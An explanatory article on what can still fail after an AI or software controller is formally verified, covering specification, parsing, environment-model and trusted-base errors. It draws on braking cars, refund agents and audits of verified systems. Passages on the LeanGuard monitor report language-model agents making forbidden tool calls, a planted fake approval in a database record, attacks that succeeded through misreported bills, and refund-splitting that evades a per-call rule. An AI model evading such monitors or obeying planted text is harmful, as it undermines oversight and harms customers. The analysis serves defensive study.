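# What Can Still Fail After an AI Controller Is Formally Verified: Specification and Input-Parsing Errors

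## What is proved when a controller is verified

Formal verification proves, with a computer checking every step, that a program or neural network meets a written specification on all the inputs the specification covers. Programmers have applied it to large pieces of ordinary software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). Engineers now also apply it to controllers, the parts of a system that repeatedly read the situation and choose an action, such as braking a car or deciding which refunds a customer-service chatbot may pay out. A growing share of controllers are AI systems or run programs written by AI.

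A system can still fail after its controller is formally verified, and which failures remain depends on what the proof covers. The proof shows that the controller's decision rule satisfies a formal statement of what it must do. It does not cover the inputs the rule depends on, such as images from a car's camera or messages a customer types to a chatbot.

### From the world to an action

A controller works in a loop. It receives evidence about the world as raw input, such as pixels, sensor signals, bytes or text. A parser turns the raw input into a structured state, a set of named, typed values such as distance = 50 m. The parser may be a plain file reader, a vision network or a language model. The policy is the controller's decision rule, a function that takes a structured state and returns an action. The action changes the world, and the loop starts again.

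| Link | Braking car | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| World | A lorry ahead is slowing down | A customer wants money back for a delivered order |
| Raw input | Camera pixels, radar signals | Chat messages, database records |
| Parser | Vision network | Language model, plus code that reads the database |
| Structured state | distance = 50 m, own speed = 30 m/s, lorry speed = 25 m/s | status = delivered, paid_with = gift card, customer_confirmed = true |
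| Policy | Rule for when to brake | Rule for when a refund may go out |
| Action | Brake | Call to the refund tool |
| Effect | The car slows | Money moves |

*LedgerAgent* (2026) reports a real refund dialogue with an agent that records what it reads from a shop's database in a typed ledger. A customer who had paid with a gift card asked for a refund to a Mastercard, but the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already holds. A check against the ledger blocked the agent's refund call before it changed anything. The agent told the customer why, and a second call with the gift card went through. The check worked because the ledger held the right payment method. If the ledger had mistakenly listed the Mastercard as the original payment method, the same check would have allowed the first call.

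### The form of the theorem

A specification, as Fonseca and colleagues define it, has two parts: the properties the system must have, and the assumptions about its environment. Write A for the assumptions, R for the requirement and π for the policy. The basic theorem about a controller is then

for every state s: if A(s), then R(s, π(s)).

The formula means that, for every state that satisfies the assumptions, the policy chooses an action that satisfies the requirement. It includes the structured state, the policy and the action, but not the world, the raw input or the parser. The proof covers the action's effect on the world only if the engineers add an environment model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions, and then only as the model describes that effect.

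Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, explain the idea with a deliberately crude car. It sits at position p on a line and must keep p above zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly and gets a new turn at least every T seconds. The theorem reads

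T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)\*] p > 0.

The assumptions are to the left of the arrow. "Ctrl" picks any velocity v for which p + Tv > 0, and "plant" is the environment model, in which the car moves at velocity v for at most T seconds. The star means that these two steps can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". For example, if the car is at p = 10 m and T is half a second, the controller can pick any velocity above −20 m/s.

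The proof is a short induction. If p and p + Tv are both positive, then every position the car passes through before the next turn is also positive, because it lies between them. The next turn therefore starts from a state that satisfies the assumptions, and the argument repeats for a trip of any length.

Their full model has two cars in one lane. The car in front may brake or accelerate in any way within its physical limits. The theorem is that the car behind never comes closer than one car length, provided it starts with enough room to stop. The braking calculation for "enough room" is in the next section.

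The theorem about the refund agent has the same form. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a monitor between a language model and its tools. They wrote the monitor in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about the code. Its policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. The monitor allows a call when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no data is missing or malformed. The theorem is that whenever the monitor allows a call, the call, the evidence about it and the history so far satisfy the policy's formal meaning.

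Sankar and colleagues need two further premises to get from the theorem to a claim about actual refunds. The evidence must accurately reflect the shop's records, and every consequential call must pass through the monitor. The theorem establishes neither of these conditions on the surrounding system.

The two theorems also differ in how far ahead they apply. The car's theorem covers an unlimited future because it contains a model of motion, while the monitor's covers one call at a time, checked against the past. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that the guarantees of runtime monitors for language-model agents typically cover single steps or short horizons.

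A controller that takes camera images directly needs no parser, but verifying it can still require the underlying state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a method for certifying such controllers that uses the state and a model of the dynamics to work out what happens next. A simulator can supply both, whereas on a real road they have to be estimated.

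### Where the AI comes in

When the policy is a neural network, engineers prove the theorem about the network itself. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the network takes in the positions and speeds of the cars and scores three actions: braking, idling and accelerating. The car takes the action with the highest score. A tool called NCubeV then searches all the states from which safe driving is possible for any where the network's choice breaks the proved rule. It produces either a proof that no such state exists or a list of the regions where one does. The computation this search needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, so for their second attempt the researchers cut the network down to two layers of 16 neurons.

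Alternatively, a language model writes the policy as a program, and a proof checker examines the program before anyone uses it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline for general coding tasks. One AI agent writes a specification in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), another writes the program, and a third revises the proof until the verifier accepts it. For refunds, the result would be a fixed function that takes an order record and returns "pay" or "refuse". Nobody has to trust the model's coding, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. But if a model also wrote the specification, a person still has to read it. Dantas and colleagues place the VeriGuard system in this family, and note that theorem proving offers the highest assurance but so far works only for agents whose behaviour is expressed as code.

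In the remaining arrangement, which LeanGuard uses, the AI proposes actions and a proved monitor accepts or blocks them. Nothing is proved about the AI itself. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen language models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on retail, airline and telecom service tasks. The models carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids when run without the monitor and none with it, as its construction guarantees. Attackers gain nothing by hiding an instruction in a database record claiming that the customer has already approved, because the monitor never counts text in tool outputs as evidence. The theorem covers only tool calls. In a separate security benchmark, 289 attacks still succeeded under the monitor, all of them causing harm through what the agent wrote to the user, such as a misreported bill.

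Prebet and colleagues use the same idea for the car. Their monitor brakes when the network chooses an unsafe action, while a variant called a shield takes the safe action with the highest network score. Amazon Web Services sells something similar for software agents. According to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each tool request and checks it against rules in Cedar, the company's language for permissions. Customers can write the rules in English, and the service converts them to Cedar.

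### What a proof adds to testing

A proof covers every input that satisfies the assumptions, including those nobody thought to try, whereas passing a test suite shows only that none of the tested inputs triggered a fault.

In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues tested their improved network on 1,000 random starts behind a car that braked hard, and it never crashed. NCubeV then found 11,059 regions of states that the random starts had missed, where the same network chooses an unsafe action. When the researchers started the simulator from a representative point in each region, with the front car braking hard, they got 8,713 crashes.

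The developers of Cedar had a similar experience with a program that contains no AI. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that they ran millions of random inputs through the system every day. This testing missed an endless loop in the component that checks rules for type errors, because inputs that trigger the loop are extremely rare. The team found the loop while trying to prove that the component always finishes.

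Neither a proof nor a test drive can replace the other. A test drive exercises the camera, brakes and wiring, which the theorem does not cover.

### Four kinds of error

A residual failure is a failure of the whole system that can still happen even when the proof about the policy is valid. It can come from the specification, the parser, the environment model or the trusted base.

A specification is wrong if a policy can satisfy it while violating what people wanted. AWS's product manual contains a small example in *Understanding Cedar policies*. The written requirement for a refund tool is "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule's condition is amount < 500, so the rule errs on the cautious side and refuses a refund of exactly $500. (Elsewhere AWS words the limit as "less than $500", which the formula would match.) A more expensive error can arise because AWS gives such rules access only to the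 user's login details and the arguments of the current call. If the shop meant $500 per order, an agent could refund $900 on one order as two refunds of $450 and satisfy the rule both times. LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier events, so they can express a limit of one modification per order, but someone still has to think of writing that limit.

A parsing error is a structured state that does not match the situation the raw input came from. If the car's vision network outputs 50 m when the lorry is 30 m away, the policy does not brake yet, which is correct for the distance it was given. For the refund agent, the value at risk is the customer's consent. Sankar and colleagues require a record that the customer confirmed the exact transaction, but their proof does not cover the step from free conversation to that record. In their experiments, a separate language-model call stood in for the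 confirmation screen, and their audit found that it had generated some records incorrectly. Given a false record, the monitor allows the call and the theorem remains true. Parsing errors also occur without neural networks. Fonseca and colleagues found that Verdi, a server with a machine-checked proof, relied on the assumption that one read from the network returns a complete request. When half a request arrived, the unproved code around the protocol tried to decode it and the server crashed.

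An environment-model error is a mismatch between the equations in the proof and how the world responds. Prebet and colleagues found one in the highway simulator that came with their case study. In the written description, "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by one step, and a low-level controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore speeds up on "brake", because its new target is 15. A proof that braking keeps the car safe does not apply to that car. The researchers switched to a setting in which the actions set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network.

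A trusted-base error is a fault in something the proof assumes is correct, such as the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime software or the hardware. Fonseca and colleagues also include the specification, but it seems better to treat it separately, since comparing a rule with what the shop wants is a different job from debugging a compiler. AWS's refund rule depends on a trusted base. Disselkoen and colleagues proved their theorems, such as that a prohibition always overrides a permission, about a model of Cedar in Lean. The production code is a separate Rust program, which the team only tests against the model. The bugs this testing missed include a wrong implementation of the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. Until the developers fixed it, a rule such as "only members of the refunds team may issue refunds" depended on faulty code, even though the theorems about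 the model still held.

### Specifications that constrain nothing

One kind of specification error is a vacuous specification, which a program satisfies without being constrained by it in any way. The proof then succeeds but shows nothing about how the program behaves.

The simplest case is a requirement that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a named condition whose definition returns "true" for every input, so any program meets it. Other requirements are merely too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification but gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. The specification is not vacuous, since it rules out negative answers, but it helps the user little more than a vacuous one would.

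A theorem can also be vacuous because of its assumptions, since "if A then R" is true whenever A is false. If an engineer mistakenly assumes that the gap to the car in front is both above 50 m and below 40 m, no state satisfies the assumptions, so the theorem holds for any policy, including one that accelerates into that car. The square brackets in the formula for the crude car create the same weakness because they mean "after every possible run". If the control rule contains a check that no velocity can pass, the model allows no movement, and p > 0 holds only because it held at the start. A proof checker accepts all of these theorems because their proofs are correct.

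A verified controller can be useless even when its specification is not vacuous. "No unapproved refund goes out" is a real constraint, but a monitor that refuses every refund satisfies it. Sankar and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran LeanGuard on the security benchmark in a read-only set-up that granted no approvals for changing data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The theorem still held because it does not require the system to complete customers' tasks.

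## How a proved policy can sit inside an unsafe system

A theorem about a policy supports a claim about the whole system only together with four further premises, one for each kind of error above. If the theorem is valid and the system fails anyway, at least one premise is false. Showing this takes a few lines once the loop from world to action is written as equations:

x′ = f(x, a, d)

o = h(x, e)

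s = q(o)

a = P(s)

Here x is the true state, such as the real distance to a lorry, and x′ is the state one step later. The next state depends on the action a and disturbances d, such as wind or another driver's braking. The raw input o depends on the true state and on conditions e, such as glare or dirt on the lens. The parser is q, the structured state is s, and the policy is P (written π in the basic theorem).

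Many proofs skip the two middle equations and give the policy the true state, so that a = P(x). Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) point out in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the standard form of their own method also assumes the controller has access to the true state. The method finds the starting states from which the worst disturbances can force a failure whatever the controller does.

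A more careful proof tolerates some error. Let B(x) be the set of structured states that the proof allows for when the true state is x. If the proof skips the parser, B(x) contains x and nothing else. If it allows for a distance sensor accurate to 10%, B(x) contains every reading from 0.9x to 1.1x. The theorem then has this form:

if x starts in I, and at every step d is in D and s is in B(x), then x stays in G.

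I is the set of permitted starting states, D is the set of disturbances the proof allows for, and G is the set of states that meet the formal requirement.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues prove a theorem of this form about a neural network that steers a car along a road 6 metres wide in a varying crosswind. If the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 m, the car never leaves the road. A car on the road is at most 3 m from the centre line, but its sensor can be off by 0.25 m, so the proof has to show that the network steers properly for every reading up to 3.25 m.

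### The four premises

The theorem is about runs of the equations. Four premises carry it over to a real system.

- Input premise: at every step the parser's output is close enough to the truth, meaning that s is in B(x).
- World premise: the system starts in I, and the real world moves as f describes, with disturbances that stay in D.
- Intent premise: the formal requirement implies the intended one. If W is the set of states that people would accept, every state in G is also in W.
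- Code premise: the running program computes P, and the theorem about P is true. The whole trusted base falls under this premise.

Suppose all four hold. By the code premise, the action at each step is P(s). By the input premise, s is in B(x). By the world premise, the next state is f(x, P(s), d) for some d in D. The real run is therefore one of the runs that the theorem covers, so all its states are in G, and by the intent premise they are all in W. The system does not fail. Turned around, this gives

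system failures ⊆ input failures ∪ world failures ∪ intent failures ∪ code failures.

A false premise need not cause a failure. For example, a car whose sensor overestimates distances by 10% is in no danger until it needs its full stopping distance. The four sets also overlap. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which on 5 October 1960 reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar. This was an input failure, because the reported missiles did not exist, and equally a world failure, because the designers had not accounted for the moon reflecting radar. A proof about how the program treated its readings would not have prevented the false alarm.

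Smith mentions two more American false alarms that are easier to classify. In one, an operator mounted a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and the computer it was on then happened to take over from the main one, so the input did not come from the sky. In the other, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of sighted missiles, which breaks the code premise.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the same point as a general rule for computers that control physical equipment: a guarantee about a model applies to the real system only if the assumptions linking the two are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions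 made up a smaller share of the support for safety claims than for performance claims. The 8.5% is probably an undercount, because some perception assumptions are contained in larger models. Even so, readers of these papers will often have to work out for themselves what the papers assume about the controller's inputs.

### The braking car

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and they start to act half a second after the command. In that half second the car covers 10 m. Braking to a standstill takes another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m, so the car needs 50 m to stop.

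The policy brakes when the distance reading reaches 50 m. If the reading is accurate, the calculation just given proves that the car never hits the lorry. (A controller that takes a reading only every tenth of a second must add 2 m to the 50 m, because the car travels that far between readings.) Prebet and colleagues' two-car theorem is a much more general version of this result, with symbols in place of the numbers. The reaction time and braking power may vary, as long as the reaction time never exceeds a stated maximum and the braking power never falls below a stated minimum.

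Now suppose the sensor reads 10% too far. The policy still brakes at a reading of 50 m, as the proof requires, but the true distance is then 50 / 1.1 = 45.5 m. The brakes start to act 35.5 m from the lorry, and the square of the speed at impact is 20² − 2 × 5 × 35.5 = 45. The car hits the lorry at about 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h.

The other premises can fail on the same road. On a wet surface where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop and hits the lorry at 8.9 m/s, which is a world failure. If instead the programmer typed "less than 50" where the proved policy has "at most 50", and the sensor updates once per metre, the car brakes at 49 m and hits the lorry at 3.2 m/s. The proved policy has an intent problem even when everything works. It can stop the car with its bumper touching the lorry, because the formal requirement was only that they do not collide.

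The standard repair for the sensor error is to prove safety for every reading within 10% of the true distance. The worst case is a reading 10% too far, so the trigger moves to a reading of 55 m. A car whose sensor reads 10% too far now brakes when it is actually 50 m away and just stops in time. With an accurate sensor it stops 5 m short, and with one that reads 10% too near it stops 11 m short. Larger tolerances require earlier braking, and allowing for readings 50% too far moves the trigger to 75 m.

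Lin and colleagues generalise this repair. They merge the policy, the observation and the parser into a single system whose only outside inputs are the disturbance and the perception error, and they look for the worst combination of the two. For simplicity, they treat the reading as the true state plus a bounded error. They argue that this loses no generality because the bound can always be made large enough to contain every error met in operation, though a larger bound makes the results more cautious.

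### An obstacle that never appears

That argument fails when the parser misses the lorry altogether. The structured state is then "road clear" whether the lorry is 100 m or 5 m away. This error can't be expressed as a percentage, and because the reading never falls to 55 m or 75 m, the car never brakes.

An engineer could try to include the error anyway by putting "road clear" into B(x) for every distance x. The policy would then have to be safe whenever the reading is "road clear" and a lorry is 50 m ahead. It could be safe then only by braking whenever the road appears clear. Lin and colleagues are right that a large enough bound exists, but with this one the car would never set off. They note a milder form of the problem in an earlier technique, for which a safety certificate may not exist if the error bound is too large.

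Smith gives the example of some traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them. A bicycle contains too little metal to be detected, so the light's controller receives the same input when a cyclist is waiting as when the road is empty.

The solution is to replace the bound with a probability. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) does this most directly. It divides the possible states into regions, estimates a range for the detection probability in each, and uses those ranges in the proof. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the parser output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield then permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. If a lorry is hard to make out, the set might be {clear, lorry at 40 m}, and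 the car brakes. If the network confidently misses the lorry, the set is just {clear}, and the car drives on. The method limits how often this happens, provided that images from the road are statistically interchangeable with the calibration images.

A shield can also use the history of observations. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, work through a two-state example that fits a road which is either clear or blocked. At first the probability that the road is clear lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector then outputs "clear", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 on a clear road and 0.2 to 0.4 on a blocked one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the road is clear is now at least

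(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and at most 0.87. If the designers require at least 0.6 before the car may accelerate, the shield blocks acceleration, because the lower figure counts.

Caution of this kind can leave the controller with no permitted action. On a grid where 50 states produce only 3 observations, Scarbro and Mangal's strictest shield reduced crashes to 6% of runs, compared with 16% for a shield that relied on a single best estimate. But the strictest shield reached a point where it permitted no action in 80% of runs, compared with 52% for the other. An older type of shield, which treats every state that could have produced the observations as possible, however unlikely, blocked almost every run of an aircraft-taxiing task at the first step. The guarantees also weaken over time. If each step is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guarantee over 20 steps is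 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, although the measured safety can be much higher.

Repeated observations of the same obstacle help less when the detector's errors are correlated. If a detector misses a lorry in one frame out of ten, and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. But if it misses the lorry because the white side blends into a bright sky, ten misses in a row are almost as likely as one. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which derives safety bounds for robots with failed detections, identifies correlation between observations as the key technical difficulty.

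### Why a monitor can inherit the error

The protection a runtime monitor adds against these failures depends on where its structured state s comes from.

If the car is 46 m from the lorry, the sensor that reads 10% too far gives 50.6 m, so the policy does not brake yet. A monitor with the same reading calculates that the car needs 50 m and has 50.6 m, and lets it continue. The policy's proof already shows that its action satisfies the rule for every s, so a monitor that checks the same rule on the same s never blocks anything. With an unproved policy, such as a large neural network or a language model, a monitor catches the policy's mistakes but not the parser's. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports this pattern in controllers with widely used safety logic, which worked as specified but still behaved unsafely, both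 when the laser sensor missed real objects and when it reported phantom ones.

If the monitor has its own radar and processing, and the car brakes when either reading falls to 50 m, the car can hit the lorry only if each device misses it or overstates its distance at the same moment. This weakens the input premise, which now requires only that at least one of the two readings be good enough, rather than one particular reading. However, the car now brakes for phantoms from either device, and it may be hit from behind when it brakes hard for nothing.

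Even a simple second source can expose an error. If a distance sensor reads 10% too far, its reading might fall by 22 m every second while the car's wheel rotation indicates that it travels only 20 m. Either the lorry is reversing towards the car at 2 m/s or the sensor is wrong. But a sensor that always adds 5 m would pass this check, since its reading would fall by the correct 20 m every second.

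Separate hardware can still fail in the same way at the same time. Fog can obscure the view of two cameras at once, and two vision networks trained on the same pictures may miss the same lorry. For the refund agent, asking a second language model whether the customer agreed is a weak safeguard if both models read the same misleading chat. It is better to have the customer press a button and ordinary code record the press, because the record then never passes through a language model. The officers who assessed the Thule alarm knew from sources other than the radar that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York and that tensions were fairly low.

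### Checking the code and the physics

Proof can help most with the code premise, since the policy and the program are both formal objects. Much of the risk is in the connections between tools. In the crosswind example, the surrounding program rescales positions between −4 m and 4 m to numbers between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network, so 3.25 m becomes 0.90625. Engineers usually write a requirement on the network's behaviour separately for training, the network verifier and the theorem prover, and judge informally that the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues built their tool to generate all the versions from one specification written in metres.

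Their tool also stores a hash (a fingerprint) of the network file, so the larger proof fails if somebody later retrains the network. The proof still treats the network's numbers as exact real numbers, while real hardware rounds them to between 4 and 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues call this an open problem. The situation is better for monitors. Prebet and colleagues describe a tool, VeriPhy, that generates the monitor's running code from the proved model, with a proof that covers the machine arithmetic.

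The world premise relates a formal model to the world, which is not a formal object. Smith argues that mathematicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but none of how models relate to the world. He once watched cross traffic get a green light while a tractor was still halfway across the junction, because the tractor was slower than the light's timing allowed for. Engineers can measure braking on wet roads and widen D to cover what they find. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* gives as its main limitation that its certificates need further guarantees before they carry over from simulation to the real world.

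A program can also test the world premise while it runs. One of the shields that Prebet and colleagues describe applies its safety check only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. But it tests the environment's behavior by comparing structured states with one another, so the test also depends on the parser.

### Why no proof settles the intent premise

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a zoo turnstile to separate what people want from what a program can be told to do. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the program cannot detect an entry. It receives signals when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. A suitable specification is therefore to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

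The turnstile program's specification guarantees the zoo a fee for every entry only if every entry needs its own push and nobody can push a locked barrier. If a visitor climbs over, the program still meets its specification, but the zoo loses a fee. This is a world failure, and both conditions can at least be checked by observation.

The intent premise is that the formalised wish matches what the customer wants. A programmer might have formalised the zoo's wish as "payments and entries alternate", which sounds right and can be proved. Jackson and Zave's imagined customer rejects it because teachers pay for a whole class and then send the children through. The correct version is that entries never exceed payments. The zoo also wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter, but no program can satisfy this wish if it is taken literally, because a police cordon might keep a visitor out.

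A proof alone cannot show that "entries never exceed payments" is what the zoo wants. The proof would need a formal statement of what the zoo wants and a derivation of that statement from the requirement. But somebody has to write that statement too, and the same question arises about it. Eventually a person has to judge that a formula matches the wish. The terms in the formula also depend on such judgements. Jackson and Zave define "coin event" informally, as the insertion of a valid coin, and a theorem cannot establish what counts as valid.

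Smith adds that it may be unclear whose wish counts. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and after several more steps a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The program can do what the technician wanted without doing what anyone else wanted. Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist, concludes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

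In 1989 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed putting a formal specification between a program and the problem it serves, so that programmers could work on the program without worrying about the problem. *Engineering and Software Engineering* argues that the two are inseparable, and gives the example of a radiotherapy machine, whose developers also have to consider how staff position and restrain the patient. A theorem about the program can be proved under Dijkstra's separation, because it holds wherever the specification came from, but the claim that patients are safe cannot.

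People can find errors in a specification even if no proof can show that it is right. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, accepts that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct, and proposes testing specifications as programmers test code, using examples that each pair an input with its correct output. A specification is sound if it accepts every example. Its completeness is the share of wrong outputs it rejects when these replace the correct ones.

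Lahiri's example is a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any input, so a program given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 could return an empty list and pass. An automated completeness test found the fault, and the repaired specification also requires every common element to appear in the result. Across the whole set of specifications, such tests found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed.

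Engineers can also check a specification's consequences. For example, they can use a prover to check whether the braking requirement guarantees a 2 m gap after the car stops, and it finds the counterexample in which the bumpers touch. The two $450 refunds that the Cedar rule allows are another such consequence. A person then has to decide whether each consequence is a mistake, but that is easier than deciding whether the whole specification is right.

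These checks need a source of judgement other than the one that produced the specification, for the same reason that a monitor needs its own sensor. *AfterVibe* (2026), which recovers written specifications from conversations between programmers and AI, counts a specification as correct if a program regenerated from it behaves like the original program. This test catches omissions, but if the original program contains a misunderstanding, a specification that copies the misunderstanding passes.

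Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For example, "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean returning 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with the tool, up from 40% without it. TiCoder can ask only about inputs where the candidates differ, so if every candidate made payments and entries alternate at the turnstile, it would not ask about school groups.

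## Audits of software that had been proved correct

Several teams have searched for faults in programs with machine-checked proofs and recorded where each fault was. Nearly all of these programs are ordinary software, such as servers, a compiler and cryptographic libraries. Their inputs are bytes in a documented format, so an auditor can usually tell which component went wrong. That is much harder when the input is a camera image or a chat.

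Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, describe more than 30 verified systems in use, including compilers, an airport shuttle and the control system of a Dutch tunnel. They avoid the term "bug-free" because the specification or its assumptions may be wrong. The audits below cover only a few systems, which the auditors chose, so the results cannot show how often verified software fails.

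### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs one service on several servers, which keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one of them breaks down. The servers stay in agreement by following a set of rules called a protocol, and protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved their protocols correct. The prototypes had 20,000 to 54,000 lines each, and the audit found 16 bugs in total.

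| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint with the outside: messages | 5 | Server mistakes part of a request for all of it |
| Joint with the outside: disk | 3 | Server assumes that a write to disk always completes |
| Joint with the outside: resource limits | 3 | Message is too large for the space set aside for it |
| Verification tools | 3 | Build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
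| Specifications | 2 | Specification allows the server to carry out a request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unproved code that connects the proved protocol to the network and the disk. This code is typically a few hundred lines long.

Verdi's misread client request, described earlier, is a plain parsing error. Clients send requests over a connection that delivers bytes in order but may divide them differently than the sender did, so one read may return only part of a request. The unproved code that passes the bytes to the protocol misjudged where the request ended, although the bytes and the protocol were both correct. The fix is to keep reading until the whole request has arrived.

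That parser failed visibly, but another Verdi bug produced a wrong structured state with no sign of an error. The code used certain characters to separate commands but did not escape them when they appeared in a client's text, so the server could read one request as two. The proved protocol then carried out a command that nobody had properly issued. Because clients expected one reply per request, the extra reply also caused them to match later replies to the wrong requests.

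A third bug resembles the car's detector missing the lorry, because in both cases the program treats a failure to observe something as evidence that nothing is there. After a crash, a Verdi server looks for a saved snapshot of its data. If the operating system temporarily failed to open the file, the server treated the snapshot as missing and answered clients as though the earlier operations had never happened.

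Other bugs at the boundary between the proof and the real system came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Chapar's protocol assumes that the network never loses or repeats a message, but its servers used a communication method that can do both. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. The developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold. The proof did not prevent the fault because the communication method lacked those properties.

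Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 reports, 12 concerned the protocol, and each system had at least one. The team warns against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems have many more features and users. The protocol bug counts are not directly comparable either, because one comes from users' reports and the other from one team's search. Still, the team spent eight months looking for a kind of bug that had been reported in all four unproved systems.

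One bug could make Verdi run out of memory for nested function calls while running code that a tool had generated from the proved source. The generated function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The two specification bugs had not yet caused wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the one in IronFleet by changing seven lines so that the server no longer discarded repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. A payment service with this flaw could pay the same refund twice. The developers disagreed that this was a bug, because their definition of the proved property did not include handling each request exactly once, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, a check in a sample client could never fail because it tested a condition that the previous line had already established.

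IronFleet's build tool also had a parsing error. It read the verifier's text output to check whether a proof had succeeded, but it stopped at the summary and missed the later message that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the tool therefore accepted and built the program, even if the program asserted a contradiction.

Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern by redundancy. A proved component violates its requirement only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching one that hides it, whereas one mistake is enough at the interface between proved and unproved code. Their tests for the interface, the specifications and the verification tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They developed the tests from these same bugs, so that figure does not show how many new ones the tests would find. They concentrated on source code and specifications,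 so they may have undercounted faults elsewhere in the trusted base.

### The CompCert compiler

CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. The proof assistant Coq has checked a proof that if CompCert accepts a program, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the resulting instructions behave as the program does.

Compilers can be tested against one another because several do the same job. Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers, and compares the outputs of the compiled programs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. By 2011 its developers had found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, of which Fonseca and colleagues count 11 in CompCert. The CompCert bugs that silently produced wrong programs were in the unproved front end, which reads the source text. Others arose because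 the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, but the next tool in the chain rejected the resulting code.

Every other compiler in the tests had bugs in its middle part, which rearranges a program to make it faster. In CompCert, where this part is proved correct, tests that took about six years of processor time found none. This is strong evidence that the middle part is sound, because the developers of Csmith had tuned their tool to find such bugs. The tests are weaker evidence about the front end, since Csmith writes fairly conventional programs and does not try to probe the obscure corners of the language. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end rules that had been wrong.

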